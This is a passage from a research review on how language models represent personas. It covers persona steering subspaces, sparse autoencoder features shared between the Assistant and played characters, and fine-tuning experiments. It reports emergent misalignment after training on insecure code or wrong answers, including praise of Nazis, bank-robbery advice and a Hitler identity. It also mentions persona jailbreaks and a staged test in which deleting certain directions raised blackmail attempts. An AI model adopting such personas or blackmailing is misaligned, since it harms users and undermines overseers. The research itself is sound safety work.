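Malik and ElSherief tested six personas on two small models. They measured some personas by counting emoji and capital letters, and had a language model rate how strongly the answers showed the others. The table gives the percentage change on 150 new mathematics problems when they weakened or strengthened each persona.

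| Persona | Llama3-8B, down | Llama3-8B, up | Qwen2.5-7B, down | Qwen2.5-7B, up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses emoji | −54.0 | +71.4 | −76.7 | +116.7 |
| Writes in capitals | −15.4 | +15.3 | −71.2 | +94.5 |
| Indian assistant | −79.1 | +93.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Replies in Chinese | −44.4 | +6.6 | −8.4 | −0.4 |
| Frustrated | −12.3 | +6.3 | −52.6 | −9.9 |
| Refuses to answer | −4.3 | +1.1 | −1.5 | +6.8 |

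Turning the persona down had a statistically significant effect in nine of the 11 cases, but turning it up had one in only four. The increases are also hard to interpret. In the formula, β = 1 leaves the model unchanged, but an appendix table labels 0 as the baseline and 1 as an increase. If the main results use the same labels, "turning up" a persona may only restore one that the method had erased.

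Malik and ElSherief tested whether the subspaces work beyond mathematics competition problems by applying three of them to other tasks. They compared the results with those from a difference of means, the usual way to make a persona vector. They scored task quality from 0 to 1. "Control kept" is the range over which the edit could vary the persona, as a share of its range on the competition problems.

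| Persona and new task | Quality lost, subspace | Quality lost, difference of means | Control kept, subspace | Control kept, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, general instructions | 0.006 | 0.034 | 23% | 138% |
| Chinese, school word problems | 0.014 | 0.128 | 85% | 200% |
| Refusal, harmful requests | 0.038 | 0.167 | 263% | 59% |

The subspace did less damage on every task, but for emoji it also lost most of its control, and an edit with little effect will also do little damage. A fairer comparison would adjust both methods until they changed the persona equally. Refusal is the only case where the subspace kept both more control and more quality. However, the quality score for that task measures whether the model did what the user asked, which a refusal prevents, so the two measures are not independent.

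### Why mathematics is an easy case

Malik and ElSherief chose mathematics because none of the personas should change the answers. Any damage a persona does is therefore easy to detect, but the experiment covers only half of the swap test, because it can't show whether answers change when they should.

"Content" is also defined narrowly here, as whatever remains in the activations after the classifiers fail and, in the output, mostly as a score for correct mathematics. The emoji persona scored only about 0.24 to 0.30 on the original problems, perhaps because the model had to stop after 150 tokens. An edit can't lower the score much if the solution is already wrong or incomplete.

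Several of the personas are formats rather than speakers. The Assistant is still the Assistant when it uses emoji or capitals, and replying in Chinese is a change of language, which models separate fairly well from meaning. The frustrated assistant is closer to an ordinary persona, but it would presumably agree with a cheerful assistant about nearly everything.

The classifiers may also have learned to detect the instruction itself. Their input was an average over the whole prompt, including the words "uses emoji", so they could work without finding a representation of a speaker. Malik and ElSherief used the same method on an instruction not to use commas. Scaling the subspace for that instruction lowered compliance with it by 44% or raised it by 10%, while compliance with other instructions changed by at most about 8%. This control is useful, but a rule about commas is not a persona. The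 method may strengthen or weaken whichever instruction the prompt contains.

The erasure also leaves some information about the persona in Llama's content part. Linear classifiers barely beat guessing there, with accuracies of 49% to 55%, but nonlinear ones identified the persona 63% to 79% of the time. The model could be using this remaining information, since its own computations are nonlinear.

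Speech research suggests that erasing speakers in general would be harder than erasing one persona. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) looks for a subspace that represents voices in HuBERT, a speech model. Subspaces estimated from 40 speakers did not generalise well to new data, and a robust one seemed to need many dimensions and data from many speakers. The voice and speech-sound subspaces were largely at right angles, but removing all linear information about the voice made speech sounds harder to recognise.

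### A test with something to disagree about

A harder test would use questions that the speakers should answer differently. Researchers could extract a subspace for the scholar of 1500 and reuse the questions about the planets. Erasing that subspace should change the scholar's answers about the planets to the Assistant's without affecting the answer to 7 × 8. Short answers would leave little room for differences in style.

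Each speaker would need a separate answer key, because a changed answer to a question such as "Where do you live?" would count as a success. The prompts should identify the scholar without mentioning the planets, because otherwise the edit might only delete a fact stated in the prompt. The subspace should also still work when the researchers describe the scholar in entirely new words.

School essays are closer to contested content than mathematics is. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models along seven traits as they answered questions from science and English classes. Steering lowered the quality of the answers, and questions that called for interpretation or argument were up to 11 times as sensitive to it as factual science questions. This result does not separate content from style. Personas may affect interpretation more than facts, but a grading rubric may also penalise a change of tone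 more heavily in an essay than in a short scientific answer.

### Personas and correct answers

A persona can change a model's accuracy even on factual questions. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked six models multiple-choice questions with and without an instruction to answer as an expert in the subject. On a corrected version of MMLU, the expert persona raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 83.4% to 85.2% but lowered Llama3-8B's from 53.9% to 52.4%. On anatomy questions, a simple expert persona lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 9%, while a longer description of the expert lowered it by only 4%.

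Averages can hide such changes. On the full MMLU, the expert persona lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 75.6% to 75.4%, but 27 subjects improved and 26 got worse. Some of those changes must be due to chance, but a stable average is still weak evidence that a change of persona has not affected a model's knowledge.

Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a persona helps only when the model understands the persona and the knowledge that goes with it, but another of their results points to a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B scored 76.7% when the prompt described the expert once, 81.9% when it repeated the description in the best-performing language, and 82.2% when it gave the description in several languages. The persona was the same in all three cases, so the additional gains came from the form of the prompt. To find out how much of the original effect comes from the speaker, researchers would need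 to compare the persona with an equally long instruction that doesn't describe anyone.

A benchmark can also miss severe damage to a model's writing. *Steering at the Source* traces personas in two small models to three attention heads in a single layer, and reports that these heads mainly affect style. Steering only those heads changed the persona while preserving more coherence than steering the whole activation. But when the researchers steered the whole activation so strongly that the text became incoherent, MMLU scores still changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. Choosing one of four answers is evidently much easier for a model than writing a coherent paragraph. The high benchmark scores after activation capping therefore don't rule out damage to the model's writing.

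### The same situation, a different reaction

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, tried to separate a persona from the situation it is in. For each of the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, they wrote 500 pairs of opposed reactions, each pair responding to a single situation. They then searched an eight-billion-parameter model for sparse autoencoder features that were active far more often on one kind of reaction than on the other.

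The selected features still distinguished the reactions after the researchers changed most of the words and grammar. The conscientiousness feature was active on 316 more conscientious reactions than careless ones in the original text, and on 329 more in the paraphrases. For neuroticism, the gap fell from 274 to 151. The features therefore represent more than particular words. But a paraphrase keeps the content of a reaction, so a feature for agreeableness could still represent kind acts, whoever performs them.

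Steering with the features changed the advice the model gave in new situations. It normally chose the more extraverted option 45% of the time, and steering raised this to 66% or lowered it to 40%. For every trait, at least 94% of its answers remained usable. Steering with a difference of means for neuroticism left only 14% or 28% of the answers usable, depending on the direction.

The same edits changed the model's scores on a test of social abilities. Strengthening extraversion improved its scores for expression and for taking another person's perspective, but lowered its score for managing details. Strengthening neuroticism made it worse at following rules and better at creative tasks. Zhang and colleagues find similar patterns in research on human personality, although some matches could arise by chance because the test measures many abilities.

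Under the swap test, a lower score for managing details is expected if the edit has created a speaker who overlooks details, but it is damage if the edit has only made the Assistant more talkative. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because it uses the same correct answers whoever is speaking.

### A persona from one language in another

Using a persona direction from one language in another varies both the speaker and the wording. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen3-32B in other languages with the English Assistant Axis. They also described each language's own axis by the words it makes the model more likely to say. For 26 of the 31 languages, the first of these words was "recommendations" or "policies", so most of the axes still seem to represent something like an adviser. They also cite Kim and Kang (2026), who found that vectors for an evil persona transfer better from languages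 with a lot of training text to languages with little than the reverse.

Changes to a model's weights can carry a personality across languages too. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that weight changes learned from English dialogues shifted the personalities of a Korean and a Chinese model in the intended direction. The changes therefore probably encode more than English turns of phrase.

Language and persona may interact even when transfer succeeds. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varied a character's personality, role and style in English and Japanese dialogues. Differences between the languages appeared only for some combinations of the three. This evidence is behavioural, so it does not show where in the model the interaction arises.

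Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, come closest to varying speaker, language and content together. They took directions for 14 behaviours, such as being funny, serious or formal, from English text. In nine models, they combined each with directions for nine languages and scored whether the answers were in the right language, showed the right behaviour and still addressed the question.

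| Method | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Add both directions at fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Adjust each strength to the activation, trained separately | 64.8 |
| Adjust each strength to the activation, trained together | 82.5 |
| Ask for both in the prompt | 72.4 |

The first three methods used the same directions. English behaviour directions can therefore work well in other languages, but the right strength for one direction depends on the context and on the other direction.

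Steering directions also interact in their effect on knowledge. In two Llama models, average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7% without steering and 62.3% with one direction at a fixed strength. Two directions lowered it to 41.6%, whereas adding their separate losses would give roughly 54%. When the strengths were trained together, accuracy was 63.9%. Some of the extra loss may come from pushing the activations outside their normal range, which could happen even if the model represented language and behaviour separately.

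A fuller test would again use questions that the speakers answer differently. Researchers could ask the scholar, in French, how many planets there are, erase the persona with a subspace extracted from English prompts, and check whether the answer changes from "sept" to "huit" rather than to "eight".

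## Inside the personas: how much of the Assistant remains in a played character

When a chat model plays a talking dog, it may replace the Assistant with the dog, or it may keep the Assistant and add a dog's manner and interests. The edits in the last section strengthened or weakened a persona as a whole, so they could not distinguish these possibilities. Danilov and colleagues compared the sparse autoencoder features that are active when a model answers as the Assistant, plays a character or tells a story. Played characters kept many of the Assistant's features, while characters in stories had almost none. But part of that contrast may come from how the researchers chose the features and wrote the prompts.

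### Sorting features by speaker

Danilov and colleagues studied Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT. They took 100 everyday messages, such as one about a broken luggage handle, and wrote 75 versions of each, every version expressing one of 25 emotions about the model, the user or someone else. The model answered these 7,500 messages as the Assistant. It also answered versions adapted slightly to suit four other characters: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. Another 5,000 prompts asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion, bringing the total to 42,500 samples.

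The researchers recorded features at layers 9, 17 and 22 of the model's 34, on the tokens between the user's message and the reply, on "you" in the message and on "I" in the reply. They dropped features that were rarely active or about equally active everywhere. For the tokens between turns, they also dropped features that depended on the exact instruction, such as those that stopped activating when "You are" became "Respond as". Finally, they steered with each remaining feature in both directions on 12 prompts, had another language model describe the change, and kept the feature only if the change was consistent. This left 108 of 11,755 features at layer 9, 225 of 31,357 at layer 17 and 196 of 26,364 at layer 22.

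Consistency alone is a weak requirement, since 40% to 72% of random directions also met it, depending on the layer. The descriptions are more informative, because 15 of the features made the model behave more like the Assistant and none of the random directions did.

Features for manner and subject mostly appeared later in the network. Five features set a tone, such as childlike speech, at layer 9, compared with 48 at layer 17 and 36 at layer 22. The number that introduced a subject, such as dogs, rose from two at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22. The speakers also had less in common in later layers. The Assistant and all four played characters shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and nine at layer 22.

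### What the dog shares with the Assistant

Of the 15 features that bring out the Assistant, four at layer 9 make it step in and comment on the task, for instance by explaining how one might play the character. Others give the character a habit, such as offering help, or make it describe itself as an AI. For four of these features, the table shows the percentage of samples in which each was active.

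| Effect of strengthening the feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Says it is here to help and chat | 85.4 | 8.4 | 28.5 | 69.3 | 14.2 | 0.1 |
| Describes itself as an AI | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Identifies itself as Google's Gemma | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

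On average, the features for the Assistant's habits were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the played characters' samples. The feature for Gemma's identity was active in more than a quarter of the samples for Poppy, a dog, although nothing about a dog suggests a language model. This makes it hard to argue that Poppy simply replaces the Assistant.

Manner and identity also seem to vary somewhat independently. Jane was the character most like the Assistant in tone and subject, while the robot was the least like it at layer 22. But the robot shared the Assistant's identity features most strongly. This may be partly because those features represent machines in general, which would explain why the robot scored higher than the Assistant on describing itself as an AI.

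### Why stories might lack the Assistant

The filter for features that are about equally active everywhere makes the contrast with stories larger. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is category *i*'s share of a feature's activity, the filter calculates

$$\frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln 6}$$

across the Assistant, the four characters and stories, and removes any feature that scores above 0.95. A feature that is equally common in all six scores 1, so the filter removes it. A feature that is equally common in the first five but absent from stories scores ln 5 / ln 6, or about 0.90, so it survives. The filter therefore discards features that the Assistant shares with everyone and keeps those that only stories lack. The figures in the table give the feature for describing itself as an AI a score of 0.949. Had it been slightly more common in stories, it would not have been in the results at all.

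At each layer, the Assistant's replies shared one to seven of the surviving features with stories and 24 to 44 with roleplay. The filter probably explains some of that difference, but it can't explain why the comforting feature was never active in stories.

The prompts might explain this. In the Assistant and roleplay samples, a user, often in distress, is talking to the model. In the story samples, the user only requests a story, so there is nobody to comfort. The apparent core of the Assistant may partly be a set of features for answering a user, which any character who answers a user will have. This would fit the evidence that models track relations such as "present speaker" more than fixed identities.

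The steering results are compatible with this explanation. Strengthening the features for the Assistant's habits changed how played characters behaved but, with one exception, did not affect characters in stories. A better test would be to have the model write Poppy's diary, in which Poppy speaks in the first person but isn't answering anyone. If the comforting feature disappeared and the Gemma feature remained, the comforting feature would belong to the conversation and the Gemma feature to the speaker. Danilov and colleagues used different characters for roleplay and stories, so they could not compare a played Poppy with a narrated one.

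It is also unclear whether Poppy needs the features that remain. Danilov and colleagues mostly avoided deleting features, because in early tests deleting a feature rarely changed behaviour they knew was tied to it. Their results therefore show what the Assistant's features can do while the model plays Poppy, but not what those features normally contribute.

### Features for immersed writing

Danilov and colleagues call writing as a character from the inside *Immersive Simulation Mode*. Two features at layer 9 distinguish it from writing about a character from a distance. One is active briefly, on 1% to 3% of tokens, and seems to start immersed writing. The other stays active through long stretches of a character's speech. The researchers later found a similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature was active at least once.

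| Feature | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Story on request | Story continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, start of immersion | 7.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 20.5 |
| Gemma, immersed speech | 4.3 | 100.0 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.8 |

In the last column, the model continued an opening without being asked for a story. Gemma's starting feature was usually inactive there, so it appears to respond to the request rather than to the fiction.

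When Gemma played Lyra, an elven archivist, it normally began by describing her spectacles and moss-green robe. When steering suppressed the speech feature, Lyra instead said, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." She kept her name and job but spoke in the Assistant's manner. This is close to the selective change that the swap test requires, but strong steering also damaged the output. Suppressing the feature during a story about a robot left little more than a repeated title.

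The speech feature may represent theatrical prose more than the fact of playing someone. It was active in only 45% of samples from Jane, who is as much a played character as Poppy but talks more like the Assistant. Neither feature identifies the speaker, since both are active for a dog, a janitor and the cast of a story.

### When the Assistant slips into character

The speech feature was sometimes active when users hadn't asked the model to play a character. This happened most often when users expressed stress about themselves (23% of samples) or anger (16%). Playful messages also activated it. One user called the model a "wise digital oracle" and asked it to settle an argument about a shared drive. The reply began with a stage direction of the model adjusting its "digital spectacles". With the feature suppressed, the model simply offered to help. This user had invited a theatrical reply,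 but the model also gave theatrical replies to users who were only upset or hostile.

To track this over a conversation, Danilov and colleagues had another language model play the user for ten turns, starting from 12 emotional messages and 12 neutral ones. Gemma's speech feature was active from the first emotional turn and averaged 72% of its usual roleplay level. Llama's feature started at zero and reached its roleplay level by the fourth turn. In neutral conversations, both features stayed near zero.

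The researchers had picked the emotional messages because they activated Gemma's feature, so Gemma's immediate response is unsurprising. They had also told the simulated user to deepen the immersion. Llama's gradual rise is more informative, but three of its conversations ended in repeated safety refusals instead of becoming theatrical, so the feature can be active without the writing being immersed.

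The check on Llama otherwise supports the main findings. Its autoencoders were trained separately, yet features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in an average of 74% of the Assistant's samples, 56% of the played characters' samples and at most 0.1% of stories. But the test reused the same messages, characters and filters, so it can't rule out that these influenced the results. All the data were in English, centred on emotions and limited to replies of 50 tokens. Longer conversations, or ones about a subject like chemistry, might show more or less of the Assistant in the played characters.

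### The Assistant's view of the user's message

If the Assistant persists while the model plays someone else, it might also be present while the model reads. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for it by comparing a Claude model with the pretrained network it came from. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a relative of the logit lens that shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

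$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This matrix is the average effect, over 1,000 texts, that a small change in the activation at token *t* has on the last layer at the same token or a later one (*t′* ≥ *t*). Multiplying an activation by the matrix and then applying the network's final step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out what the model is generally disposed to say rather than the next word in one text.

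In one test, a user has taken Tylenol and feels better. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model if the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" if it was 1,000 mg. In the pretrained model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Sofroniew and colleagues had found that the "terrified" vector rises at 8,000 mg, which could have been how any careful reader would respond to danger. The comparison with the pretrained model suggests that much of this response comes from post-training.

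The pattern held in three small sets of prompts. The user mentioned a bereavement in passing in nine prompts, described a hazard without noticing it in ten, and asked the model to choose something and keep it secret in seven. During the user's message, words for the Assistant's sympathy, warning or choice tended to rank much higher in the post-trained model than in the pretrained one, though both models represented them once the reply began. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the pretrained network's readings on these messages as being about the user instead. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that post-training frees the activations on the user's words to represent the Assistant's response, because the network no longer has to predict what the user will say next.

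So an activation on a user's word can represent both the user's situation and the Assistant's reaction to it. A monitor that finds danger or grief there may be detecting the Assistant's reaction rather than the user's situation. This may also help explain why the Assistant's preferences affected what Claude wrote in the user's turn in the coin-flip experiment.

### Traces of disapproval

Gurnee and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters, from a demon to a parent. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, the lens frequently ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" near the top. The words did not rank highly when the model answered as Claude, or when the pretrained network was given the same text. They also appeared in 12 conversations in which the Assistant gradually drifted out of character without being told to play anyone. The researchers interpret this as the model keeping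 track of its departure from what Claude would say.

However, "fictional" may simply describe the text. The same word appeared when Sonnet 4.5 read a staged safety test in which it could blackmail an executive, and there it marked the situation as artificial. Another language model had written the drifting conversations, so Sonnet 4.5 was reading lines it might never have produced. Deleting the directions for "fictional" and related words during the blackmail test raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues report no equivalent deletion during roleplay, so the effect of these directions on a played character is unknown.

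In another experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its reply with the option it had rejected. The lens showed a strong "BUT" right after this. The "BUT" was much weaker in the pretrained network, and also when the forced answer was a factual error or a mistake about someone else's preference. The model still argued for the rejected option 88% of the time. The Assistant's preference evidently remained in the activations while the text expressed the opposite one, which is a small but direct case of the model representing the speaker separately from what is said.

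### The Assistant as a point of comparison

Behaviour offers some independent evidence that the Assistant remains available when the model plays other personas. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. The model then judged, as each character and as the Assistant, whether it had written each summary. The characters usually recognised their own work, but their mistakes were asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with probability 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with probability 0.30.

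For characters unlike the Assistant, the best predictor of these claims was

$$H_{\text{Assistant}}(x) - H_e(x)$$

where *H* is the average entropy of the model's predictions as it reads summary *x*, either as the Assistant or as character *e*. The pirate tends to claim a text that is easier to predict for a pirate than for the Assistant, whoever wrote it. When other personas took the Assistant's place in the formula, the Assistant still ranked among the best three of 23 for seven of the eight most distinctive characters.

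Asvin G. suggests that the model treats the Assistant as the default alternative author, but the evidence is only correlational. The Assistant may work well in the formula because it writes plain prose, which makes its entropy a convenient measure of how unusual a text is. The Assistant was one of the worst reference points for characters similar to it.

Pushing a single neuron can change the Assistant's account of itself. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* tested this by pushing each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asking, "Who are you?" Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4%) gave an identity other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. The largest pushes were larger in magnitude than a typical whole activation, so a neuron that triggers the virus reply does not necessarily represent viruses in normal use. The project used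 only one question, and a language model labelled the replies, but no person checked the labels. In a rerun of 580 of the clear cases, 536 gave the same result.

### What counts as one speaker

Whether Poppy is a second speaker or the Assistant playing a character depends partly on how one counts speakers. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin ask which entity would have the beliefs and preferences if a language model has anything like them. They reject the network as a whole because it behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. They also reject the hardware, because several servers may handle one conversation and one server may handle many. The remaining candidates are the conversation, a persona within one conversation, and a persona across every conversation that uses it.

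These options give different counts. One example is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot.

| Case | By conversation | By persona within a conversation | By persona across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat drifts from the Assistant to Aura | one | two | two |
| Two chats stay with the Assistant | two | two | one |
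| The Assistant briefly plays Poppy | one | one, if Poppy is only a role | one, if Poppy is only a role |

The last row relies on a distinction between a *role*, which the model can play superficially, and a persona in their stricter sense, which is a stable profile that recurs across contexts. They classify Darwin as a role, citing the finding that playing him leaves a model's truth readings mostly intact. They also describe work by Berczi and Kim in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a more deeply induced Voldemort did not.

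The case for counting by conversation rests on the information that attention carries from earlier tokens to later ones. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, a feature for the rhyme "rabbit" is active before the second line begins and guides the words that lead up to the rhyme. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations connect the steps much more richly.

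This reply is weaker than it looks, because the same network can rebuild nearly the same activations from the transcript, as it routinely does when a conversation moves to another server. But the stored activations do affect behavior independently of the text. In a preliminary experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen3-32B had become Aura and moved its stored activations for past replies towards the Assistant, leaving the text unchanged. They then asked each version ten times who it was. The original called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the edited version always called itself a language model.

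Counting each persona as a separate speaker keeps each speaker coherent. Aura and the Assistant want different things, so treating them as one speaker makes the conversation harder to predict. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. For writing a phishing email, the value along this direction is low for the Assistant but high for an evil persona, so the preference seems to belong to the persona. Aura and the Assistant might still be one speaker, because people usually consider someone the same person after a brain injury changes their character, and because Aura can use everything the Assistant learned earlier in the chat. Counting a persona as one speaker across many conversations creates a different problem, since two users could tell Aura incompatible things and that speaker would then believe both.

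The feature counts fit the idea that Poppy is a role, because much of the Assistant remains active while Poppy speaks. They give less support to the idea that a persona is a distinct set of mechanisms that recurs across conversations. At layer 9, each of the five speakers had more than half of the selected features, so their mechanisms overlap heavily. This overlap would make the boundaries between speakers a matter of degree, and they would look sharper in later layers than in early ones.

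Both persona views also work best if personas have natural boundaries, like the basins described earlier. The features for immersed writing switch on sharply in Gemma, but they can't mark such a boundary. If they did, an angry question about a luggage handle could create a new speaker for one reply. Llama's gradual rise doesn't settle whether personas have such boundaries, because it is an average over 12 conversations and would look gradual even if each conversation switched suddenly at a different turn.

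Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether a persona stays active while the user is talking. They kept Qwen3-32B close to the Assistant during its own replies in the Aura conversation and left the user's turns alone. During the user's turns, readings along the Assistant Axis were almost the same as in the unedited conversation. Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those turns and returns to its own persona when it replies. This seems to conflict with the warnings that Gurnee and colleagues found during the user's message, but the axis may follow the user's manner while other directions represent the Assistant's reaction. The two studies also used different models, and the Qwen result comes from a single conversation.

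Applying the Jacobian lens to that conversation would be a useful next step. If "fictional" still appeared at the start of each turn after the model had become Aura through its own replies, the Assistant would probably still be present in the background, and it would make sense to call Aura a role. If the word faded as the model became Aura, the case for counting two speakers would be stronger.

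## Fine-tuning experiments: when content changes the speaker

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on new examples, changing its weights so that the effects last beyond a single conversation. It is another way to test whether speaker and content are separable. Training a model on assistant turns that contain faulty code can change the Assistant's whole character. If the model had learned speaker and content independently, the same training should make the Assistant's code worse but leave its character unchanged.

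### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the replies didn't mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On eight questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 20% of its answers were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a rate of 6% on a wider set of 48 questions.

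Betley and colleagues compared this model with two others:

| Training data | What the user asks for | Code in the reply | Broadly misaligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | help with a program | insecure | yes |
| Secure | help with a program | secure | no |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | insecure | no |

The educational and insecure datasets contain the same replies, so learning to write insecure code can't by itself explain the change. Marks and colleagues explain it with their persona selection model, by asking what sort of character would give each reply to its request.

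Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious author puts a flaw in 50% of replies and a benign author in 1%, so that each flaw multiplies the odds of malice by 50. If the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, one flawed reply raises them to 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. A second, independent flawed reply raises the probability to about 71%. But if a teacher asks for a flawed example, either author would supply one, so the odds don't change.

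### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the new speaker inside the network. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They generated wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned. After training on the wrong answers about car maintenance, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

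To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 features whose average activity had risen. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

Wang and colleagues call the most powerful of the ten the *toxic persona* feature. It is active on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Since the feature responds to characters in ordinary pretraining text, fine-tuning probably strengthened a representation that the model already had.

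Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong answers, such as advice never to see a doctor, tended to activate features for satire and sarcastic fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd replies. Fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers tended to activate a feature for understatement instead. A human reader would draw a similar distinction, because someone who says never to see a doctor may well be joking. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like the original model steered with a single feature, so the new speaker seems to be a blend of traits rather than a single villainous character stored in the model.

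Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and many became misaligned. Their written reasoning sometimes referred to the character they had adopted, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. In this training, the models received only scores for their own replies, so they can't have copied a villain's manner from someone else's text.

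The change was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. We would expect this if the original fine-tuning had changed which persona the model used and left its other personas intact.

However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a confound in their own experiments on reversing misalignment. They alternately fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, and 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this and protect it against further risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues used different data,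 so this doesn't overturn their result, but it does make a quick recovery weaker evidence of a switch in persona.

### Harmless answers that identify someone

Experiments with harmless data make it less likely that models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice only learn to be harmful in general. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 personal questions that asked for answers in an unusual format. The answers to the personal questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when a new question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the general test questions were misaligned. Without the format, it said it was ChatGPT and behaved normally. Many people like Wagner, so the model must have combined the answers to work out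 whose they were, and it then took on other traits of that person.

Training a model on old-fashioned words can make it write as if it were from an earlier period. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then generated the statement that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Bird names don't imply a number of states, but an author who used those names would probably have given that number.

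In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular answers to questions about art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained on popular preferences did not. This is harder to explain as an inference about the author, because unpopular taste is not usually associated with malice. The model may have inferred a contrary or sarcastic author, but that explanation comes after the fact, and a theory that can find a suitable author for any result is difficult to test.

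### Other explanations for the shift

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* contrasts the inference account with an *accumulation* account, in which the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. To compare the two, the study used the directions it had extracted from Qwen2.5-14B before any fine-tuning on bad advice. It had obtained them by having the model read identical answers from reckless and cautious speakers.

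| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice as usual | 27.7% |
| Remove the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions instead | 27.5% |
| Add the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning | up to 45.4% |

This supports the inference account, because changing a representation of the speaker that existed before fine-tuning can both prevent and produce the effect. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. It may have removed the model's ability to write as any bad character, in which case it did not separate the speaker from the content. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning cut misalignment by about a third.

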